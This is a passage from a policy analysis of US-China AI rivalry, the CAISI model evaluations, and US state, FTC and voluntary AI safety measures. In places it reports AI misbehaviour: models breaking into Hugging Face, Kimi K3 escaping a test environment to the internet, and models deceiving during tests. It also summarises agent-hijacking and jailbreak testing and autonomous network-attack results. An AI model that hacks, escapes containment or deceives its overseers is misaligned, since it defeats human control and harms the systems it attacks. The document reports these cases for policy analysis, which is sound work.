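Bessent, the treasury secretary, made a simpler version of the argument in November 2026. He said American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Abiri collects older versions. Sam Altman of OpenAI has presented the race as a contest of values that democracies need to win. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Congress in 2023 that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries.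 Some researchers add that they need access to the most advanced models to learn how to make them safe.

Much depends on whether the leader would use its lead for safety. In the model it always does, because the lead has no other use. In reality, an American company a year ahead of every Chinese competitor may be only weeks ahead of another American company, and has to keep moving fast. The government could slow all the American companies together by imposing a common standard. But companies often oppose such standards by arguing that the United States must protect its lead over China, even though that lead was supposed to allow time for caution.

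In June 2026, the government forced Anthropic's best models off the market and asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, both for security reasons. A government that cared only about the race would hardly have done this, which counts against the strongest version of this complaint. The security frame can make caution look like a concession, but it also gave officials grounds for imposing caution.

### Security arguments against racing

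Some people who think in terms of national security regard the race itself as the threat. Abiri cites, for example, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. It warned that an aggressive American effort to build human-level AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, could destabilise the world.

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which China steals the parameters of an advanced American model. Both countries then hurry to scale up their systems, the remaining margin for safety disappears, and the governments draw up plans to attack each other's data centres. Abiri argues that a rumour alone could start a crisis, because a government that believes its rival is months from a breakthrough may act before anyone can check.

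This reasoning applies the standard international-relations idea of the security dilemma, in which one state arms itself for protection, its neighbour sees a threat and arms as well, and both end up less safe. It leads to recommendations such as secure storage for models, ways to verify what a rival is doing, and direct lines of communication. These are easier to justify to security officials than an appeal to common humanity, because none of them requires the two countries to trust each other.

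Arguments of this kind show that a security frame doesn't have to favour racing, but they have had less influence in Washington than the argument for a lead. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race.

### The talks of autumn 2026

The US and China reached several small agreements on AI in 2026, so naming China as the adversary did not make cooperation impossible.

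The United States and China held a dialogue on AI shortly before Xi Jinping visited the White House in late September, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, even though Trump was rejecting AI guardrails in public. At the summit, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The leaders reached no formal agreement on AI, but American officials had already announced plans for an incident line, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) explain in *Before the first AI crisis*.

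Late on 25 September the White House confirmed that the United States and China would have a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. But it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other.

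The two governments used different names for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", while the Chinese text refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is minor, but it suggests that they had settled the details only loosely.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which gives no details. Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

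Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military action on its own. In the Chinese state news agency's account (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*), Xi calls for cooperation against AI's security risks and says the technology must remain under human control, but the account doesn't mention military decisions. Neither government has explained how the military pledge would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

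Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the restrictions would test a fragile détente. Bessent told CNBC that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview called for the United States to keep its lead.

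These talks are evidence that a security frame doesn't rule out cooperation. If anything, security concerns gave the two sides something to discuss, since a hotline is mainly useful between governments that distrust each other. Xi also described AI's dangers as "security risks" in English translation, but the Chinese word can also mean safety.

In the race model, the military pledge could lower e. Each country would have less reason to fear the other's success if it believed that the winner's AI would never start a war by itself. But neither side can check the other's promise, so the effect is probably small. The talks set no minimum for s. The incident channel might stop an accident from turning into a war, but it gives developers no new reason to prevent the accident.

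### Which came first

The rivalry with China predates the new names. In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should "occupy the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". A year later the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence used far more language about militarization than about regulation. Abiri dates the dominance of the race frame in AI policy to 2022. In January 2025 Trump signed an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", more than four months before his commerce secretary announced CAISI.

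In the United States, the rivalry came before the security mandate. Lutnick told the centre to assess rival countries' systems because the administration already saw AI as a contest. If he had kept "safety" in its name, the chip restrictions and the talk of dominance would almost certainly have continued.

Britain has used the security label for its AI work without treating that work as a race with China. Kyle defined security mostly in terms of weapons, hackers and criminals, and his institute spends much of its time finding faults in American models. But Britain has little chance of beating either superpower, so its government has less reason to see caution as losing ground. We therefore can't infer from the British case what would happen if a leading AI power defined security in the same way.

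Security framing can worsen the rivalry with China even if the rivalry came first. The clearest sign would be an official using a testing body's findings about Chinese progress to defeat a domestic safeguard. The public record contains no clear case of this. OpenAI's offer in March 2025 came close, but it came from a company, not an official, and was made before CAISI had that name.

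## Are evaluations now aimed at adversaries rather than domestic developers?

The American centre's published evaluations are aimed at China. All five model assessments it has published since June 2025 concern Chinese models. But over the same period it also tested American models under agreements with their developers, and it kept most of those results private. It appears to have published no new model assessment since July 2026.

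### The published assessments

| Published | Model | Developer and country | What the centre measured | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek, China | Capability, cost, security, censorship, adoption | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China | Capability, censorship, adoption | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones |
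| 1 May 2026 | V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | Capability and cost | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | Capability, hacking, security, safeguards | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with mixed safeguards |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (joint report with UK AISI) | Moonshot AI, China | Hacking | Far behind the best American models, but willing to attempt attacks |

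As of early June 2026, NIST's news list for the centre included no assessment of an American model from after the renaming. It did include two joint pre-deployment tests with Britain from the Biden years, one of them of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The closest later item, the September 2025 notice about work with OpenAI and Anthropic, left the details to the companies. The centre therefore stopped publishing full reports on American models about a year before the White House reportedly told it to stop publishing.

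The centre focused on China partly because it was instructed to. Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The centre's list of duties covers the capabilities of both "U.S. and adversary" systems but does not mention publishing the American results.

An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026 said that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That seems to conflict with the two July reports, issued after the June order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, described that order as a pause on public reports while officials carried out Trump's executive order. Officials may have exempted Chinese models at first. But the assessment of Kimi K3 was still the latest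 on NIST's news list in mid-August, and the assessment of GLM-5.2 was the latest on the centre's own page on 24 November. The Associated Press description therefore fits the months since July, at least for reports on particular models.

NIST also announced a new AI evaluation platform in July (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A different NIST division runs it, so it doesn't fill the gap in the centre's reports.

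Even the reports on China have become narrower. The senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party complained in August that the latest ones left out propaganda and censorship, which the Action Plan had specifically asked the centre to study (Khanna 2026). In its December 2025 report, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. The May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro contained no such test. It came out a month before the June order, so the order can't explain the omission.

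### Models tested and models reported on

According to NIST, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers by May 2026, but it had published only three model assessments since the renaming, all of Chinese models. Some of the 40 evaluations may predate June 2025. Even so, most of the centre's testing was probably domestic, although its publications give the impression that it focused on China.

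CAISI has published some results for American models in its reports on Chinese ones, because it needs a comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores on ExploitBench, a test in which a model receives a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser and tries to build an attack from it. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% of the available points, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. The American models ran with some safeguards switched off to show their full ability.

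A week later, a joint report with Britain no longer named the American models. According to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, the report compared Kimi K3's score of 32.2% at writing attacks with an average of 76.2% for top American models. The British institute names American models in its own reports, so the anonymity may have been an American condition.

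### How CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's (2026) report on DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most detailed example of how CAISI compares the two countries. The report used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in five domains. The figures below are percentages of tasks solved, except in the last row.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
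| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | No result | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
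| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Capability score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where it helps examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of succeeding. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best matched the record of successes and failures. It weighted the five domains equally, as well as the benchmarks within each domain.

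It then converted ability to a scale on which 400 points mean a tenfold difference in the odds of success. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times higher. On a task where DeepSeek has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76%.

To express the gap in months, CAISI plotted the capability of 35 models, based on 16 benchmarks, against their release dates and drew a trend line through each country's leading models. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have now reached. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

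CAISI gave margins of error for the capability scores but not for the eight-month estimate. The chart also includes only publicly released models, so it leaves out Mythos Preview. The best American model was therefore further ahead than the chart suggests.

### Objections to the eight-month figure

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a survey of newly released open models, trace most of the gap to three benchmarks.

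- **CTF-Archive-Diamond** consists of hacking puzzles. CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of them and estimated the overall score.
- **PortBench** asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. CAISI built it and keeps it private.
- **ARC-AGI-2** tests abstract reasoning. CAISI scored it differently from the public leaderboard.

CAISI's weighting gives more influence to the three benchmarks on which DeepSeek did worst. Hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, while three mathematics benchmarks share a domain. If the weights are applied to the nine benchmarks alone, DeepSeek's worst three carry half the total. A single ability score can't represent a model that nearly matches GPT-5.5 in mathematics but is far behind it in hacking.

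Brand and Lambert also object to the harness, the software through which a model reads files, runs commands and tries again. CAISI used a simple one for every model, with a fixed limit on text. Developers train their models to work in more elaborate harnesses, so a simple one can understate a model's ability. *Latest open artifacts (#15)* (Lambert and Brand, 2025) made the same objection to the September 2025 report, arguing that a weak harness had understated DeepSeek's ability on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. But the simple harness probably holds back American models too, so it isn't obvious whether it widens or narrows the gap. Brand thinks the best open models are closer to the closed ones than Lambert does.

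Keeping tests private stops developers from training on the questions, so the complaint about private tests is weaker than it first appears. Only PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 were non-public, and an outside foundation runs ARC-AGI-2. CAISI also created the hacking benchmark, but describes it as public in its July report. CAISI also says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. Outsiders still can't check PortBench for faulty tasks, though the fuller description CAISI had promised would help.

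Other estimates put the gap at somewhat less than eight months. Brand and Lambert cite an index from the research group Epoch AI that has shown a gap of three to seven months since January 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) cites estimates of about seven months and quotes DeepSeek's own technical paper, which puts the lag at "approximately 3 to 6 months". CAISI's report leaves a starker impression because it contrasts its eight-month estimate with DeepSeek's benchmark results, which put V4 Pro level with models only two months old.

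The choice of benchmarks also affects comparisons over time. In July CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before it. DeepSeek's gap had been eight months. The smaller gap may partly reflect rapid Chinese progress, but the July calculation also left out ARC-AGI-2, where DeepSeek had done especially badly.

### The cost comparison

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than an American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

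CAISI chose the American model by excluding those that did significantly worse than DeepSeek on public benchmarks and those that cost significantly more per token, the small unit of text developers charge for. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained. This is a sensible way to compare models of similar ability, and the margins of error on the two models' capability scores overlap. But the whole comparison depends on one product, and excluding expensive models means that DeepSeek is compared with the cheapest American competition. A customer deciding whether to replace GPT-5.5 with DeepSeek would see a much larger saving.

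CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the money customers spend on failed attempts. That omission matters most for difficult work. GPT-5.4 mini cost less than the other model for new input but more for output, so which model is cheaper depends partly on whether a task involves more reading or more writing.

Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, raised a more practical doubt. He pointed out that DeepSeek lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers, so the model's low price meant little for the time being.

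### What the July reports asked instead

The DeepSeek V4 Pro report scores the model's hacking ability but doesn't test whether it would help someone commit a crime. A very able model might still refuse. The GLM-5.2 report tests both ability and refusal, which makes it much more useful to someone worried about catastrophic misuse.

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on 10 ExploitBench tasks, which asked it to build working attacks without stating a malicious purpose, so an attacker could avoid refusals by leaving out the motive.

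GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the test shows that the safeguards are weak, but not that the model would help anyone make a weapon.

It did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. In September 2025, CAISI had found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions.

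These comparisons between countries are partly comparisons between open and closed models. CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers run for the public. It tested GLM-5.2 without any, which is the right test for a model that anyone can download and use that way. An American open-weight model tested the same way might show some of the same weaknesses.

The July reports suggest that hacking ability is spreading quickly. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking four months after Anthropic released that model. Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it did better still. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American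 models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts.

The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. They called the assessment preliminary because their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone.

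### Competition or public warning?

Critics have good grounds for saying that these reports serve American competition with China. Announcing the September 2025 results, Lutnick said "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The reports also include download counts, prices and months of lag, which an official would want to know about a commercial rival but which are of little use in judging whether a model could help kill people. Senator Budd, in his letter about the halt to publication, praised the reports partly for helping to maintain American leadership.

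The findings are less one-sided than Lutnick's presentation. CAISI listed DeepSeek V4 Pro's lower cost among its main results, although the September report had found an American model 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best. CAISI also credited GLM-5.2 with resisting hijacking. An office that only wanted to promote American products would have had little reason to include either finding.

Supporters of the reports can answer that open-weight models deserve public warnings because nobody can recall them. When the Commerce Department objected to Fable, Anthropic switched it off within hours. Z.ai could not do that with GLM-5.2, and anyone who downloads the model can alter its parameters so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Companies can learn from a warning what attackers will soon be able to do, even though it doesn't make the model safer. The Kimi K3 report came out only four days before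 the date by which Moonshot planned to release the parameters.

This is a strong argument for publishing the Chinese reports, but it applies to open-weight models from any country. Google and other Western developers also released open models in the spring of 2026, but CAISI published no separate assessment of them. That may be because the Chinese models were stronger. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model in the world.

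The need to warn people about open models also doesn't justify silence about closed ones, which are better at hacking. In the joint report, the leading American models gained full control of the target software in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Closed models are easier to withdraw and monitor, but OpenAI didn't learn that its own models had broken into Hugging Face until about a week later.

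A better defence of the silence is that CAISI might lose access to unreleased models if it published embarrassing results, though the British institute has published such results and kept its access. The British reports give the public some information about American models, but Americans have to rely on a foreign government and the developers themselves for most of what they know about these models.

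The five reports on Chinese models also cover only part of the catastrophic risk those models might pose. They examine the weakness of the models' safeguards, but none considers whether a model might deceive its operators or escape their control. Khanna's letter cites a researcher's report that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August and reached the open internet.

Since then, Z.ai has announced GLM-5.3, which it says outperformed Mythos 5 on a hacking benchmark, according to *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (Semafor, 2026). Moonshot has released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) calls the largest open model in the world. The American centre does not appear to have published an assessment of either model. If Z.ai's result is accurate, network defenders need such assessments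 more now than they did in July.

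## Would another framing, or a different design, have done better?

State transparency laws have done more to bind American developers than the security framing has, and they require companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. But no alternative to the security framing has given testers access to classified knowledge. Better design could reduce most of the framing's drawbacks, though the main proposals depend on Congress, which had enacted none of them by early December 2026.

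### Transparency laws in three states

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models that rests on public safety and transparency.

- **California's SB 53** has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.
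- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.
- **Illinois's SB 315**, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and has similar requirements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

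California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developers' control. The last of these is loss of control, which the American testing centre's official duties don't mention.

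None of this stops a company from releasing a dangerous model. Developers write their own frameworks, and California sets no level of danger above which a release becomes illegal. In the race model's terms, SB 53 requires each developer to disclose its level of safety but sets no minimum.

The definition of a reportable incident also has a gap. As enacted, SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is physically injured. It separately counts a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that it had nothing to report. Any report a developer does file goes to state officials and is exempt from California's public-records law.

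Private groups have gone to court over the same break-in. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco that relies on California's computer-fraud law and invokes SB 53. If the case goes to trial, the plaintiffs could obtain internal documents that neither the state nor the public has seen.

Only California's law was in force during 2026, so we know little about how these laws change companies' behaviour.

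### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate companies for unfair or deceptive practices without waiting for a new AI law. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026) also reported, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives twelve days later, on the day the company was pitching its share offering to investors.

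These demands are compulsory, while the testing centre, CAISSI, has to ask for access. They are also about incidents in which models hacked websites or behaved deceptively during tests, so a consumer agency is now examining something close to loss of control.

But the FTC has to connect what it finds to consumers. It might show that a company advertised safeguards it didn't have. It would have more trouble with an unreleased model that attacked another business, because the developer's customers may not have suffered. An approach based on deception also gives developers a reason to promise less. And consumer cases tend to focus on everyday harms. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

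The investigation has produced little public information so far. Most of what outsiders know about the subpoenas comes from an unnamed source. The documents would become public only if the agency brought a case or published its findings.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which the director of national intelligence leads. Because he has a role in both consumer protection and national security, a company that angers the White House in one field may face pressure in the other.

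### The voluntary pact

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to Duball, the controls are supposed to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models and prevent them from hacking other systems. On paper, the pact deals with loss of control more directly than the centre's mandate does.

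Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about 10 people would oversee it, but he announced no way to enforce it. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already taken or promised some of the same steps.

Recent evidence on self-policing is mixed. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns, although no law required it to. But Duball also cites a New York Times report that the company had ignored staff warnings about security months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

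The administration soon wanted more than promises. Within two weeks of the signing, the Super Intelligence Force announced that all AI companies must immediately report incidents to the government and fix the causes. According to Curi, it was responding to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. Curi doesn't identify a legal basis for the mandate.

### How the approaches compare

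| Approach | Catastrophic risk | Binding on American developers | Public information | Classified knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security testing by the US centre | Weapons and cyberattacks, with little on loss of control | No | Reports on Chinese models, but few results for American ones | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, including loss of control | Since January 2026 | Safety frameworks | No |
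| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | From January 2027 | Safety frameworks | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Safety frameworks | No |
| FTC investigation | Only through harm to consumers or deception | Companies must answer the subpoenas | None unless the agency brings a case or publishes findings | No |
| September 2026 pact | Yes, including alignment | No | The text of the promises | No |

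The state laws do better than the security frame where it is weakest, on domestic developers and public information, but they do worse on expertise. A Californian official who reads a developer's framework can see that the company tests whether its models help with nerve agents, but can't tell whether it tests them with the right questions. Anthropic needed a federal agency's secret knowledge to build its classifier for nuclear weapons.

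A developer can both obey SB 53 and take part in federal testing, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. The approaches compete mainly for advocates' time and for political attention.

### Was federal politics closed to other frames?

Supporters of the security framing can object that the states succeeded because they didn't have to contend with federal politics. If Congress and the White House would have rejected any federal "safety" measure, we can't learn from the California and New York laws what else could have kept a federal testing office open in 2025.

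Some evidence supports this objection. Trump has continued to oppose federal legislation on AI. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete and that agreement was "elusive", according to Duball. Congress rejected the ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but Republicans were promoting similar language again by November 2025, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

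The security framing also had a legal advantage. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a system in which developers would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies do with a new medicine. It concludes that federal agencies would need a new law from Congress to create such a system, partly because American courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. An administration acting on safety grounds would have had to wait for that law, whereas on security grounds it could use export controls immediately. The resulting licensing system had no published requirements, however.

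But some members of Congress were open to a transparency frame. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Its first part deals with frontier models and would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, report accidents and hire licensed auditors. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* gives the penalty as $1 million per violation.

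The draft faced opposition mainly because it would also have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), while industry critics thought the audits too aggressive. Transformer judged that the provision on state laws left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

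So a Republican who specialises in AI was willing to sponsor binding transparency rules, and the dispute over state laws did more damage than any distaste for "safety". The break-in at Hugging Face then created another opportunity. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for a committee vote on a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and wanted to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

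Obernolte's attempts to write the testing centre into law allow a rough comparison of the "safety" and "security" labels. In February 2025 he said he would try again to codify what was then the AI Safety Institute, after a failed effort in 2024 (Baksh, 2025, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*). His bill of June 2026, which would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, won a unanimous committee vote. The vote is some evidence for the security label, but Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in the meantime may also explain it, and Congress has not enacted this version either.

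The objection is therefore right about the testing office in 2025, since SB 53 doesn't show that Lutnick would have kept an institute with "safety" in its name. The objection is weaker as a defence of the whole strategy, because people worried about catastrophic risk could also work in the states. The same companies have to obey state laws, and anyone in Washington can read the frameworks they publish for California. The main weakness of the state route is that Congress could override those laws with a single statute.

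### A founding statute and steadier funding

Obernolte's bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would make the centre less politically fragile by establishing it in law. A commerce secretary could no longer abolish or redefine it with a press statement. Transformer expects that a legal foundation would also help the centre attract staff and resist political influence. If the White House gave informal instructions, the centre's officials could at least point to duties set by Congress.

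The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but that would only permit the spending, and Congress would decide each year how much to provide. Even the full amount would be less than a quarter of the British institute's annual budget. Obernolte also proposed removing a limit on how many specialised technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number.

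A statute could also make two of the current drawbacks permanent. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, evaluations would stay voluntary and confidential, and the law would protect information shared by companies from public disclosure and regulatory use. Developers would probably be more candid under these terms. But the centre could find a serious danger in an American model and be unable to tell the public, and regulators might be unable to act on the finding.

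Transformer reports that lawmakers have discussed moving the centre from the Commerce Department to the departments of Energy, State or War. One reason is that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning people about a profitable product. The Energy Department has national security expertise and agreements with AI companies on supercomputers. Moving the centre there might improve its technical work, but would also bring it closer to the secretive institutions whose influence critics fear.

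### Public summaries of classified tests

The Associated Press report carried by ABC News compares AI testing with car safety testing. The federal road safety agency crashes cars into walls, analyses what happens to the dummies and sets national standards. It also publishes the data, and drivers can understand the results without an engineer's drawings.

A summary of a classified AI test could work similarly. It might rate a model for each type of risk and state when it was tested and how much access the testers had, without revealing their questions. This would reduce secrecy and correct the impression that only Chinese models need examining. Britain's publications show that a security body can report on named American models and keep testing them.

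An official could easily defeat a legal duty to publish test results by writing summaries too vague to use, or by publishing only results that embarrass China. The duty would therefore have to cover every model the centre tests and set a deadline soon after each model goes on sale. The centre should also have to list the tests whose results it withholds, so that Congress and the public know what to ask about.

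Another problem is that testing is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad rating can decline it. The centre could publish the names of companies that refuse, but Congress would have to make testing compulsory to prevent refusals completely. Congress would also have to make an exception to the confidentiality rules in Obernolte's bill.

### A federally sponsored laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new research centre that the Commerce Department would sponsor and an outside organisation would run. The United States already has laboratories of this kind, such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages for NASA.

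The proposal is strongest on staffing, because an outside operator could pay more and hire faster than the civil service. New PhDs who join an AI company often earn twice the federal pay cap, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. An outside operator could also let researchers publish, and some staff could hold security clearances for tests that need them.

A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares a full one to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent laboratories of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up. If Lutnick had announced one when he renamed the US institute in June 2025, it might have opened around December 2026, after most of the events that made it seem necessary.

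The laboratory would address both the loss of staff and the risk that political officials soften a finding. Its researchers would work for the operator, so the White House couldn't give them orders directly. But the laboratory would still be partly within the chain of command. The Commerce Department would set its goals and oversee its contract, Congress would have to keep funding it, and the testing centre would help supervise it. If the White House directed the centre, it could influence which questions the laboratory studied.

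A sponsor can also weaken the arrangement, as past laboratories show. The Energy Department responded to concerns about how it managed its laboratories by increasing oversight, which led to complaints of micromanagement. Critics of other laboratories have worried about how openly agencies renew the laboratories' contracts and whether the work spreads beyond its original purpose.

The Federation of American Scientists wrote its proposal for the laboratory to suit the Trump administration's agenda. The laboratory would help promote American exports, look for security problems in foreign models and advise on export controls. It would also study how to understand and control AI systems. A new laboratory with these tasks could repeat the centre's emphasis on foreign competition, so its independence would matter most if its contract guaranteed the right to test American models and publish the results.

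### Independent audits

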